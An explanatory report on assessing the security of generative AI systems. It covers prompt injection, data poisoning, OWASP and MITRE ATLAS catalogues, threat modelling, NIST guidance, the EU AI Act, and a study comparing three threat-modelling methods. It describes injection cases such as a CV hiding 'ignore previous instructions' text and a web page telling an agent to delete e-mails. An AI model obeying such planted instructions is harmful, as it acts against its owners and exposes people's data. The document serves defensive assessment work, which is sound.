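# Security risk assessment of generative AI systems: how it is done and whether it finds flaws before attackers do

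## What a generative AI risk assessment covers

A security risk assessment is a structured attempt to find out what could go wrong with a system, judge how likely and how harmful each possibility is, and decide what to do about it. A generative AI system is a model that produces text, code, images or actions, together with the software, data and tools connected to it. Assessing one takes more than an ordinary software review, because some of its worst weaknesses are not in the program code. For example, an instruction hidden in white text in a PDF can be enough to make the system act against its owner's interests.

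The main argument for regularly assessing generative AI systems, with tests aimed at each system's weak points, is that owners will find serious flaws before attackers exploit them. Evaluating this empirical claim requires some knowledge of how these systems work, where attackers get in, and what each kind of assessment can detect.

### One request, step by step

A company might give its recruiters an assistant that runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained to continue text. A recruiter might ask it which of this week's applicants meet the requirements for an accounting post, and tell it to invite the best three to an interview.

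1. A web application checks who the recruiter is and accepts the request. This is ordinary software, with ordinary flaws.
2. The application puts the system prompt in front of the request. These are the operator's standing instructions: score applicants against the job description, never reveal salaries.
3. It searches the company's files and adds what it finds, here the job description and the applicants' CVs. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
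4. It adds memory, meaning notes from earlier sessions, such as this recruiter's preference for morning interviews.
5. The model receives all of this as one run of text and continues it. The continuation may be an answer, or it may be a call to a tool such as the calendar or the e-mail account. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. A system that can act through tools in this way is an agent.
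6. The application displays the final answer in the recruiter's browser.

Some of that text comes from strangers, such as the applicants who wrote the CVs. Tool results can also contain outsiders' words, if the assistant opens an applicant's website or reads a reply to an invitation, and so can memory, if the assistant saved a note based on a CV. The request itself is safe only if the recruiter is honest, and with a public chatbot anyone can type it. Each of these is a threat vector, a route by which an attacker can reach and harm a system. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that the attacker can use along the way. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, warns that internal systems are exposed as well as public chatbots. For example, only employees can log in to the recruiting assistant, but any applicant can submit text that its model reads.

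### Instructions and data in one stream

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem underlying prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He compares it with SQL injection, an attack that web developers have known for nearly thirty years. The attacker types a database command into a field meant for a value such as a surname, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sets the command in advance so that the database treats whatever arrives in the field as a value. This works because a database engine handles commands and values differently.

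An LLM has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It computes a likely next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. If a CV contains hidden text that tells the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, the model processes that text in the same sequence of tokens as the operator's instructions. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. It is indirect when the text is in material the model reads, such as the CV, and direct when the attacker types it.

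Developers try to separate instructions from outside material by training models to give some instructions priority, marking outside material with tags, and running detectors over it. David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder, but he warns against any product whose maker claims to stop prompt injection. He is most wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program. David C doesn't claim to have proved that it can't be fully fixed in an LLM, but he thinks there is a good chance that it never will be, so he wants owners to limit what a tricked model can access.

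One rule he recommends comes from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. While processing a CV, the recruiting assistant could do only what an applicant could do. It could not open other people's files or send interview invitations. Owners will often be tempted to bend the rule, because sending invitations is part of what the recruiter wanted the assistant for.

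Testing is also difficult because the same input can produce different outputs, as Amazon's cloud business AWS mentions in *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*. The software around a model usually picks each token partly at random from among the likely ones, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. If a hidden instruction takes effect in one run out of ten, a tester who tries it ten times still has about a 35% chance of never seeing it work (0.9 to the tenth power), and needs 22 tries for a 90% chance of seeing it work at least once. Even after a hundred failures in a row, the true success rate could still be about 3%. These figures generously assume that the runs are independent and that the tester has already found the right wording. The attacker's position is easier, since an applicant who hides the instruction in a CV and sends it to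 a hundred companies with the same assistant can expect about ten successes.

A single pass or fail is therefore weak evidence, so careful testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal. This rate also goes out of date. According to *AI Insights*, tests and safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model version or vendor to another.

### Threats by point of entry

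The prompt box is the most obvious way to attack a generative AI system. In direct prompt injection, a user enters a prompt that overrides the system prompt. AWS gives the example of a public health application that is made to return other patients' data. In system prompt leakage, a user gets the system to reveal its standing instructions. A job candidate might, for example, get a recruiting chatbot to reveal the score below which it rejects people. *AI Insights* advises that no defence should depend on keeping such information secret. Attackers can also use the prompt box to run up costs. In an attack known as denial of wallet, a script that sends a chatbot thousands of long questions overnight can leave its owner with a bill too large to keep the service going.

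Attackers need no login to plant instructions in documents or web pages that the model will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. AWS's examples include a hidden line in a CV and a web page that tells the model to disregard its user and delete the user's e-mails. Attackers also hide instructions in images attached to e-mails, hoping that the software that processes images is less well defended. Someone with access to a shared folder can poison the data the assistant retrieves, for example by planting a false hiring policy that the assistant then repeats as fact. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's commentary, points out that an injection stored in memory or in the document collection affects every later session that draws on it.

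Other attacks take place before the system receives its first request. An attacker can poison training data to make the finished model misbehave when a certain phrase appears, for instance by publishing pages that a model developer is likely to collect. An attacker can also reach the system through a supplier. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists model repositories, training infrastructure and software components with back doors among the targets. The recruiters' employer would suffer a supplier attack if it installed a new version of a PDF reader that copied every CV to the attacker's server.

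A model's output can also cause harm. Sensitive data can leak, for example when a recruiter asks about typical pay and the assistant quotes a colleague's salary from a file that nobody should have indexed. Unsafe output handling means that other software uses the model's output without checking it. For example, an application might display a reply containing a script that an applicant smuggled in, which then runs in the recruiter's browser. Excessive agency means that the model has more permissions, tools or independence than its task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an extension that should read one user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everybody's, and another that deletes files without asking the user to confirm.

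How much the other threats matter depends largely on the system's agency. A hidden instruction in a CV is a nuisance if the assistant can only write a summary for a human to read, but it can cause a data breach if the assistant also has access to every applicant's file and an e-mail account. David C estimates the damage by asking what would happen if the attacker had those tools directly.

### The OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS

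Assessors do not have to think of all this from scratch. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, has published a Top 10 for LLM Applications since 2023. The current edition came out in August 2026. OWASP (2026) credits it to hundreds of contributors, who for the first time compared their own judgement with thousands of recorded incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten in this order:

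| Rank | Risk | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Any text that reaches the model |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Outputs that carry confidential data to people with no right to it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Tools, permissions and actions without human approval |
| 4 | Supply chain | Models, data and software from outside suppliers |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Material that shapes the model or its answers |
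| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests with no limit on number or cost |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible answers on which a person or program acts |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The system prompt and other text that operators keep from users |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The database that the system searches for relevant documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Software that displays or runs outputs without checking them |

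Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the categories are those of the 2025 edition. Eight of them changed rank, however, and system prompt leakage became the broader "hidden context exposure". Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth.

OWASP's ranking mixes opinion and evidence. Prompt injection would not make the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would be just as low if attackers seldom tried it, or if victims failed to notice or report it, and the incident record is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. For the same reason, a company cannot prove that its defences work by pointing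 to an absence of known attacks. Misinformation ranks only seventh, although it is among the most frequent risks in the incident data. An assessor can safely use the list to check that nothing is missing, but it would be a mistake to treat its order as the order of priority for a particular system.

In December, OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents, which partly restates these risks for systems that act. Its top entry, agent goal hijack, covers malicious content that changes an agent's goal. Tool misuse, supply chain weaknesses and memory poisoning also resemble entries in the older list. Other entries are new or newly separate. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists unexpected code execution, insecure communication between agents, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. For example, a recruiter might approve an agent's fifty-first action because the previous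 fifty were fine. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* adds identity and privilege abuse, and the security company NeuralTrust mentions cascading failures and rogue agents. In a cascading failure, one agent's error spreads to others. A screening agent might wrongly record that an applicant holds a licence, a scheduling agent then books the interview on that basis, and a third agent drafts the contract.

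While OWASP lists risks, MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US research organisation MITRE, describes what attackers do. MITRE (2023) modelled it on ATT&CK, its existing catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and draws the entries from real attacks and realistic demonstrations. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage, such as gaining initial access or copying data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. An assessor can use ATLAS to break "prompt injection" into steps, for example: an instruction in a CV poisons an entry in the assistant's memory, and data then leaves through a call to the e-mail tool. ATLAS covers all kinds of AI, so some of its case studies do not involve generative systems. One records losses of more than $77 million after an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system.

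The most useful feature of ATLAS for setting priorities may be its label for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by this label and that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. The catalogue is growing fast enough to need them. ATLAS had 66 top-level techniques in September 2025, and Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a vendor's page, put the number at 101 in August 2026. Some of that growth presumably comes from more work on the catalogue rather than from new kinds of attack.

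Chang and colleagues argue that ATLAS and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the field. They work for Cisco, and their comparison gives Cisco's own framework full coverage on all seven dimensions, so it deserves somewhat less weight. They also give ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools. That rating is hard to reconcile with MITRE's release three months earlier, which added techniques for agents' memory, configuration and tools. They are still right that an assessor who only works through a published list will miss whatever is specific to the system being assessed.

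### The four questions

Threat modelling supplies that local knowledge by working out from a system's design who could attack it, where and how. AWS requires a threat model before its application security process can begin, and organises the work around four questions from the threat-modelling expert Adam Shostack.

*What are we working on?* The builders draw a diagram of how data moves from request to response. They also write down their assumptions, the reasons for design decisions, and the kinds of data the system handles. For the recruiting assistant, the diagram would show internet text entering the same prompt as the company's own instructions, and an arrow leading to the e-mail account.

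*What can go wrong?* The team checks the diagram against the public lists, often together with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat. AWS has its teams write each threat as a sentence in a fixed format that gives the source of the threat, what the attacker needs first, the action, the impact and the asset harmed. For example, an applicant who can upload a CV can hide instructions in it, which leads the assistant to e-mail other applicants' details to an outside address, harming the confidentiality of the applicant records. The format is clumsy, but to use it the team has to state who gains access to what. The team can then break the most serious threats into individual attack steps, since a defence usually blocks a single step.

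*What are we going to do about it?* For each threat, AWS suggests at least one control to prevent it and one to detect it. Some of its examples are specific to AI, such as a permission check on risky actions that takes no input from the prompt. Others are long-standing security practices, above all least privilege, which gives each component only the access it needs. A control that addresses most of the listed threats should come first. Sometimes the answer is to drop the feature. David C writes that an LLM may be the wrong choice where the owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

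To answer *Did we do a good enough job?*, the team tests the controls and reviews its own process. AWS turns the threats into automated test cases and also uses them to set the scope of penetration tests. It advises teams to agree in advance on which events reopen a threat model, such as new threat intelligence, features that change the data flows, and changes to login or logging. Its examples should also include a switch to a new model version, because tests transfer poorly between versions.

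### What each kind of assessment contributes

Threat modelling needs only a design, so it can begin before anyone has written code, when removing the model's access to the e-mail tool takes almost no work. It produces reasoned guesses and misses whatever the participants didn't think of. Scoring ranks the known flaws but finds no new ones. For example, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, which helps a team with time for only five repairs choose which to make.

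Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, with its owner's permission. A successful attack proves that a weakness is real, which a diagram cannot do, and a good red team also finds attack routes that no one had drawn. A failed attack proves much less, because the result depends on the team's skill, time and number of attempts. A penetration test is a narrower, time-limited and authorised attempt to break into a defined system, and it produces a list of findings. The fixed scope makes the test easier to buy, repeat and compare from year to year, but anything outside that scope stays untested. In an audit, someone independent checks an organisation's records and controls against a stated standard. Auditors can establish whether the company tests at all and whether anyone acted on last year's findings, which outsiders otherwise have little way of knowing. However, they may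 not test the model with hostile prompts themselves.

### Four conditions for the claim

The claim that assessment protects a system is really several claims in a row. For a given flaw, all of the following have to hold:

1. The assessment finds the flaw.
2. It finds the flaw before an attacker does.
3. The owner fixes it.
4. Someone checks that the fix works.

Whether an assessment finds a flaw depends on its scope and on testers making enough repeated attempts. Public evidence on how well assessments find flaws is biased in two ways. Companies have little reason to announce weaknesses they found and fixed privately, so the well-known cases tend to be failures. When companies do describe their own testing, they choose what to include.

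An owner can more easily establish that an assessment found a flaw than that it found the flaw before attackers did, because the owner may never learn that someone quietly exploited it. When an outside researcher finds a flaw and reports it in confidence, the owner's own assessment still missed it, even if no attacker found it first and no users were harmed.

*AI Insights* points out that LLMs have long release cycles and do not get the overnight patches that people expect for other software. The company that runs the recruiting assistant probably can't change the model, but it can remove a tool, narrow a permission, or require a person to approve an e-mail before it goes out. A fix for prompt injection usually blocks one way the injected text can cause harm and leaves the model as easy to fool as before.

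Repeating the original attack once is not enough to check the fix. A filter that blocks one phrase will pass a retest with that phrase and fail against a paraphrase, and a new model version can undo a repair that worked on the old one. Attacks can also fail by chance. If an attack succeeded in one run out of ten before the repair, and the repair did nothing, 22 runs in a row would still all be clean about one time in ten.

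## What NIST guidance and EU law ask for

A company that wants to assess its generative AI system can start from voluntary guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a law that carries fines for companies that break it. Both call for adversarial testing, in which someone tries to make the system fail, but leave much of the detail to the company.

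### NIST's Generative AI Profile

NIST issued a general guide to AI risk in January 2023 and a supplement for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in July 2024. Most people call the supplement the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. NIST's project web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed it in mid-2026 but also announced a revision of the 2023 guide. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST applied the same instruction to the supplement, it would affect the entries on false information, bias and the environment, but probably not the one on security.

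The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning confident falsehoods
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and overly uniform outputs
- poor interaction between people and AI, such as over-reliance
- damage to information integrity, such as large-scale disinformation
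- weaknesses in information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
- problems in the value chain, meaning data, models and software from suppliers

Most attacks on the recruiting assistant fall under information security. A leaked salary also counts as a privacy risk, and a tampered PDF reader as a value chain risk.

NIST suggests more than 200 actions for these twelve risks and sorts the actions into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and limits on acceptable risk. *Map* covers establishing what the system is for, who uses it and what could go wrong. *Measure* covers testing and tracking, and *manage* covers deciding what to do about the results, including whether to switch the system off. Each action has tags for the risks it addresses, so a security team can pick out the ones tagged "information security".

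The description of that risk has two halves. Generative AI can help attackers break into other systems, and it is itself a new target, for example for prompt injection and data poisoning. The tagged actions would take the recruiters' employer through roughly these steps:

1. *Govern:* Add the assistant to the company's inventory of AI systems, build a threat model, and plan how to halt the system if its risk becomes unacceptable.
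2. *Map:* Schedule regular adversarial testing, and use red teaming to look for failures that nobody foresaw.
3. *Measure:* Red-team the assistant against prompt injection, data poisoning and attempts to copy the model. Check that further training has not weakened its protections, and that those protections still work. Record how many recommendations from security checks the company has carried out.
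4. *Manage:* Set procedures for repairs, give the people affected a timeline, and review afterwards how the company handled each incident.

This sequence covers finding flaws, fixing them and checking the fix, but it has two gaps. First, the repair timeline applies to problems that trigger the company's incident response. If a red team finds that a CV can make the assistant e-mail other applicants' details, but no attacker has done it yet, no suggested action sets a date for the repair. Second, the profile advises companies to set minimum thresholds for approving a release, but it tags this advice under weapons, confabulation and dangerous content. A team that filtered the list for security would miss this advice, though it would still find advice to use red team results in release decisions.

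NIST warns in an appendix that current tests before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or a poor match for real use. A recruiting assistant that behaves well in a test with ten invented CVs may behave differently once it can search five years of personnel files. For red teaming, NIST describes teams of specialists, ordinary users or both, and teams in which an AI system does some of the attacking, which can cost less. It does not recommend a particular type of team for prompt injection.

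### NIST's unfinished work on AI cybersecurity

Two newer NIST projects deal with cybersecurity in more detail. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues apply NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from December 2025. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that the draft's tables propose a priority from 1 to 3 for each security outcome. These priorities would help a small team decide where to begin, whereas the 200-odd actions in the Generative AI Profile are unranked.

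NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026 and planned a fuller public draft for the same year. It held three working sessions in April and May, but in November its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US government departments to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changed the names of both projects, but NIST left its earlier documents unchanged.

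The second project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls such as access limits and logging. An overlay is a selection from that catalogue, adjusted for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead released *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. As of its October 2026 update, the project page still listed no draft for assistants or agents, the two kinds most exposed to prompt injection.

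### Whom the EU AI Act binds, and from when

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or uses it under its own name. An employer that builds its own recruiting assistant is therefore a provider, while one that buys an assistant is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, and telling the provider about risks.

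Articles 9 and 15 apply to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the recruiting assistant qualifies. A 2026 amendment moved the start date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, so the assistant's provider still has time to comply. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028.

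General-purpose models, which can serve many different applications, follow an earlier timetable. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Using such a model in a recruiting assistant does not by itself bring a company under Article 55.

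### What Articles 9, 15 and 55 require

Article 9 requires risk management throughout a high-risk system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. Before the sale, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. After the sale, it must update the assessment with what it learns from monitoring. For the recruiting assistant, a leak of applicants' personal data would clearly count as a risk, but the theft of the employer's price list probably would not, because it threatens nobody's health, safety or fundamental rights.

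Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must withstand outsiders who exploit their flaws to change how they are used, what they produce or how well they perform. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with a ready-trained component), adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a mistake), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The article does not name prompt injection, which is first on OWASP's list. Its general wording still covers a CV with hidden instructions, and the definition of an adversarial example arguably does too. However, a provider that treated the named attacks as a checklist could overlook prompt injection.

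Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. Signatories must examine four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They report their tests and results to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models.

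These tests mainly concern harm a model could do to society at large. They cannot show whether a hidden instruction would make one company's e-mail assistant forward confidential files, because that depends on the tools and permissions the company has given it. An office assistant that summarises e-mail is also not normally high-risk. So none of the three articles requires anyone to test that assistant as a complete system for prompt injection.

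Other EU laws fill part of the gap. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly, where appropriate. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires most of them to test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select some firms that must undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. A bank whose loan officers depend on a generative assistant may therefore have a firmer testing schedule than the AI Act would give it.

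### The two templates compared

| | NIST's Generative AI Profile | AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 9 and 15) | AI Act, most capable models (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Article 55 is binding, with the same maximum fines; the Code is voluntary |
| How often? | "Regular" testing, with no interval | Before sale, then continuing review, with no interval | Under the Code, an updated report at least every six months for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions |
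| Who may test? | Preferably people who did not help develop the model | The provider itself, for recruitment and most other listed uses | Under the Code, the provider and qualified outsiders, with exceptions |
| What must the company report? | Nothing beyond what other laws require | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code, and test results |

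The difference in legal force may be smaller in practice than the table suggests. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, regulators and plaintiffs could use the voluntary Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for reasonable security. If the recruiting assistant leaked applicants' records, the applicants' lawyers could ask why the employer had skipped steps that NIST recommends. That prediction comes from a legal commentary on a preliminary draft, and no court has to follow it.

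The duty to report serious incidents applies only after harm, such as injury, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. If a tester finds the e-mail flaw in the recruiting assistant and the provider repairs it in time, the provider has no incident to report. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies earlier, but still only after attackers have found the flaw. Since September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Both duties therefore add to the bias towards failures in what outsiders learn about assessment.

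### Paperwork or findings

One objection to such rules is that they produce paperwork rather than findings. A provider could write a forty-page risk file for the recruiting assistant and record "prompt injection: tested, no issues" after pasting one well-known attack phrase into one CV. An official who checked only that the file was complete would have no reason to reject it.

The NIST profile partly supports this objection. It suggests nine actions for evaluating security and resilience, but only one consists of attacking the system. Three others deal largely with the origin and labelling of AI-generated content, including a survey of how authentic users think it looks. A company could complete many of these actions without learning whether instructions in a stranger's CV could make its AI system use the company's e-mail account.

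Defenders of the rules can reply that the rules set deadlines and make specific people responsible for fixing flaws. Without them, security testing competes with the launch date, and findings may sit in a shared document that nobody has to act on. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale and keep test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Authorities can demand those reports, so a manager who has signed one has a personal reason to get the flaw fixed and the fix tested.

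The reply is convincing on repairs, but a signature does not make a tester more skilful or add attempts to a test that was too short. The deadlines have also changed. The Act was originally due to apply to the listed high-risk uses in August 2026, sixteen months before the current deadline. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the supporting technical standards were not ready. Articles 9 and 15 do not yet bind anyone, so there is no record of flaws found because of them.

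### How good a test must be

Neither template defines an adequate test. NIST leaves the thresholds to each organisation and sets no minimum number of attempts or maximum acceptable attack success rate. But it warns against drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests, which would rule out relying on the single CV in the forty-page file.

Article 9 goes slightly further. It requires "probabilistic" thresholds, which suit a system that can give different outputs for the same input, and the provider cannot choose them after seeing the results. The provider can still choose a weak threshold, such as no successful attacks in ten attempts, which an assistant with a real flaw could pass by luck. A regulator could object that this threshold is not "appropriate", as the Act requires, but would have no official figure to compare it with.

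The Code of Practice is the most demanding of these texts. It requires qualified teams to run reproducible evaluations, with enough effort to find what a capable attacker could get from the model. But it doesn't set a number of attempts or a pass mark, and it covers only the few companies that develop the most capable models. The Act relies on technical standards to specify its requirements for high-risk systems more precisely. Until those standards exist, the maker of a recruiting assistant has to decide for itself how many hostile CVs to test it with.

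## Three threat-modelling methods tried on one company's system

Neither NIST nor the AI Act prescribes a threat-modelling method. Researchers have published several for AI systems, but most have little evidence from outside the papers that introduced them. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues tried three of these methods on one company's system and asked its developers what they thought of the results (*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, July 2026). The study is joint work by the Hamburg University of Technology and CREATUM, the German company that supplied the system.

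### The system and its diagram

CREATUM's system reads e-mails from customers, including PDF attachments, and writes market reports for them. It also registers customers and displays dashboards. It runs on Microsoft's Power Platform and uses language models through the Azure OpenAI service. Like the recruiting assistant, it mixes text from outsiders with the company's own records.

The researchers drew the system as a data flow diagram, which shows where information enters, where it goes and where it stays. These diagrams have four kinds of element: external entities, which are people and systems outside the system, such as customers; processes, which change or check data; data stores, which keep it; and data flows, which carry it between the other elements. CREATUM's diagram has 2 external entities, 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. Three of the processes use a language model.

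An analyst using Microsoft's STRIDE checklist goes through the diagram and asks how each relevant threat could happen at each element. In the usual version, a process can face all six kinds of threat. Data flows and data stores face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while external entities face spoofing and repudiation. For CREATUM's full diagram, that would mean 166 questions.

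The step that processes PDFs has one incoming flow, the e-mail attachments, and two outgoing flows, a status message and the attachments' metadata. An analyst who applied STRIDE to this process might write:

- *Spoofing:* Someone sends a PDF from an address that looks like a customer's.
- *Tampering:* Someone changes the attachment before the model reads it.
- *Repudiation:* The system keeps no record of which PDF led to which entry, so the sender of a harmful file can deny having sent it.
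- *Information disclosure:* Details from one customer's PDF end up in metadata that another customer can see.
- *Denial of service:* A customer attaches a 5,000-page PDF, and reading it uses up the month's budget for model calls.
- *Elevation of privilege:* A sentence in the PDF makes the model do something the sender has no right to do, such as marking a rejected file as accepted.

The last entry is prompt injection, but only an analyst who already knows about prompt injection would write it. Others might stop at file permissions. The "Tampering" category doesn't help much either, because the PDF arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it, and a check that the file is unchanged would pass. Even before generative AI, an evaluation of STRIDE by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, which the Hamburg researchers cite, found that the method took a lot of time and that analysts tended to overlook threats.

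AI-specific methods try to make up for the analyst's missing knowledge with a catalogue of known attacks on AI.

### From 337 search results to three methods

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the research database Scopus in June 2025 and got 337 results. They kept English-language papers from established venues that worked from a system's architecture and covered threats relevant to generative AI. They narrowed the results to 137 papers by screening titles and abstracts, then to eight by checking the full texts.

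Only four of the eight papers targeted generative AI, and two of those described the same tool, so the researchers tested every method they had classed as suitable. They had hoped to use only methods with a case study, but had to make one exception. Their text implies that the exception was ADMIn, but their table lists AIaaS as the method without a case study. The table is probably right, because the ADMIn paper contains two case studies.

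**AIaaS** ("AI as a service") is a threat-modelling method that Gülen, Tuna and colleagues developed at the telecoms company Ericsson for AI services in future 6G networks. They describe it in *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024). The analyst draws a data flow diagram and sorts the system's assets into data, models, environment and processes. For each group, the method lists STRIDE threats and possible countermeasures. The threats include attacks familiar from older machine learning, such as copying a model or working out what data it was trained on.

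**ADMIn** (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) is short for "attacks on dataset, model and input". The analyst starts with a ready-made diagram of how developers build AI software, from collecting data to running the finished model, then deletes the steps that don't apply and adds any that are missing. The analyst then checks each step against a catalogue of nine attack types. One is prompt injection, which the paper places under STRIDE's elevation of privilege. Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss tried the method only on an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photos and on software that detects potholes. Neither accepts text prompts, so the entry on prompt injection was not tested.

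*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes **ThreatFinderAI**, a web tool for threat modelling in seven steps, from choosing what to protect to estimating financial losses. The user draws the system with 72 symbols for AI components, such as prompts and trained models. The tool looks up threats that match the symbols in MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and a catalogue from the EU's cybersecurity agency. The user then selects the relevant threats and gets a list of countermeasures for them.

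Von der Assen and colleagues tested the tool at a law firm that wanted a language model to draft letters from customer data and case files. The firm's main concern was keeping customer data confidential. The tool found ten assets and showed the four that mattered for confidentiality, including the case files. The team set the case files aside because they came from an outside service and were not critical to the firm, but their outside origin is the reason to examine them for prompt injection. The team ended up with three threats, all about customer data leaking, and none was a hostile case file. A team that ranks assets by value can easily exclude the ones an attacker would use to get in.

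### What the methods covered

The Hamburg researchers applied the three methods to the processes that use generative AI and to the data flows in and out of them. They analysed four such processes, although they had counted three in the diagram, and they don't explain the difference. The four processes handle PDFs, handle validated e-mails, prepare customer records and write customer reports. To compare the methods, the researchers matched each threat to the 2025 edition of OWASP's list:

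| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | No | All 4 processes | All 4 processes |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | All 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | All 4 processes and 3 outgoing flows |
| 3. Supply chain | No | No | No |
| 4. Data and model poisoning | All 4 processes and 5 incoming flows | All 4 processes and 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming and 3 outgoing flows |
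| 5. Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| 6. Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| 7. System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 9. Misinformation | No | No | No |
| 10. Unbounded consumption | PDF and report processes | PDF and report processes | PDF and report processes |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine applicable categories, and AIaaS covered three. All three methods combined covered only four.

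For the PDF step, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI both identified the most important threat, an instruction hidden in a customer's file, but AIaaS missed it. All three found that oversized or hostile files could exhaust the system's resources. ADMIn also rated the two outgoing flows differently, because the metadata could leak sensitive details but the status message contained too little information to be worth stealing.

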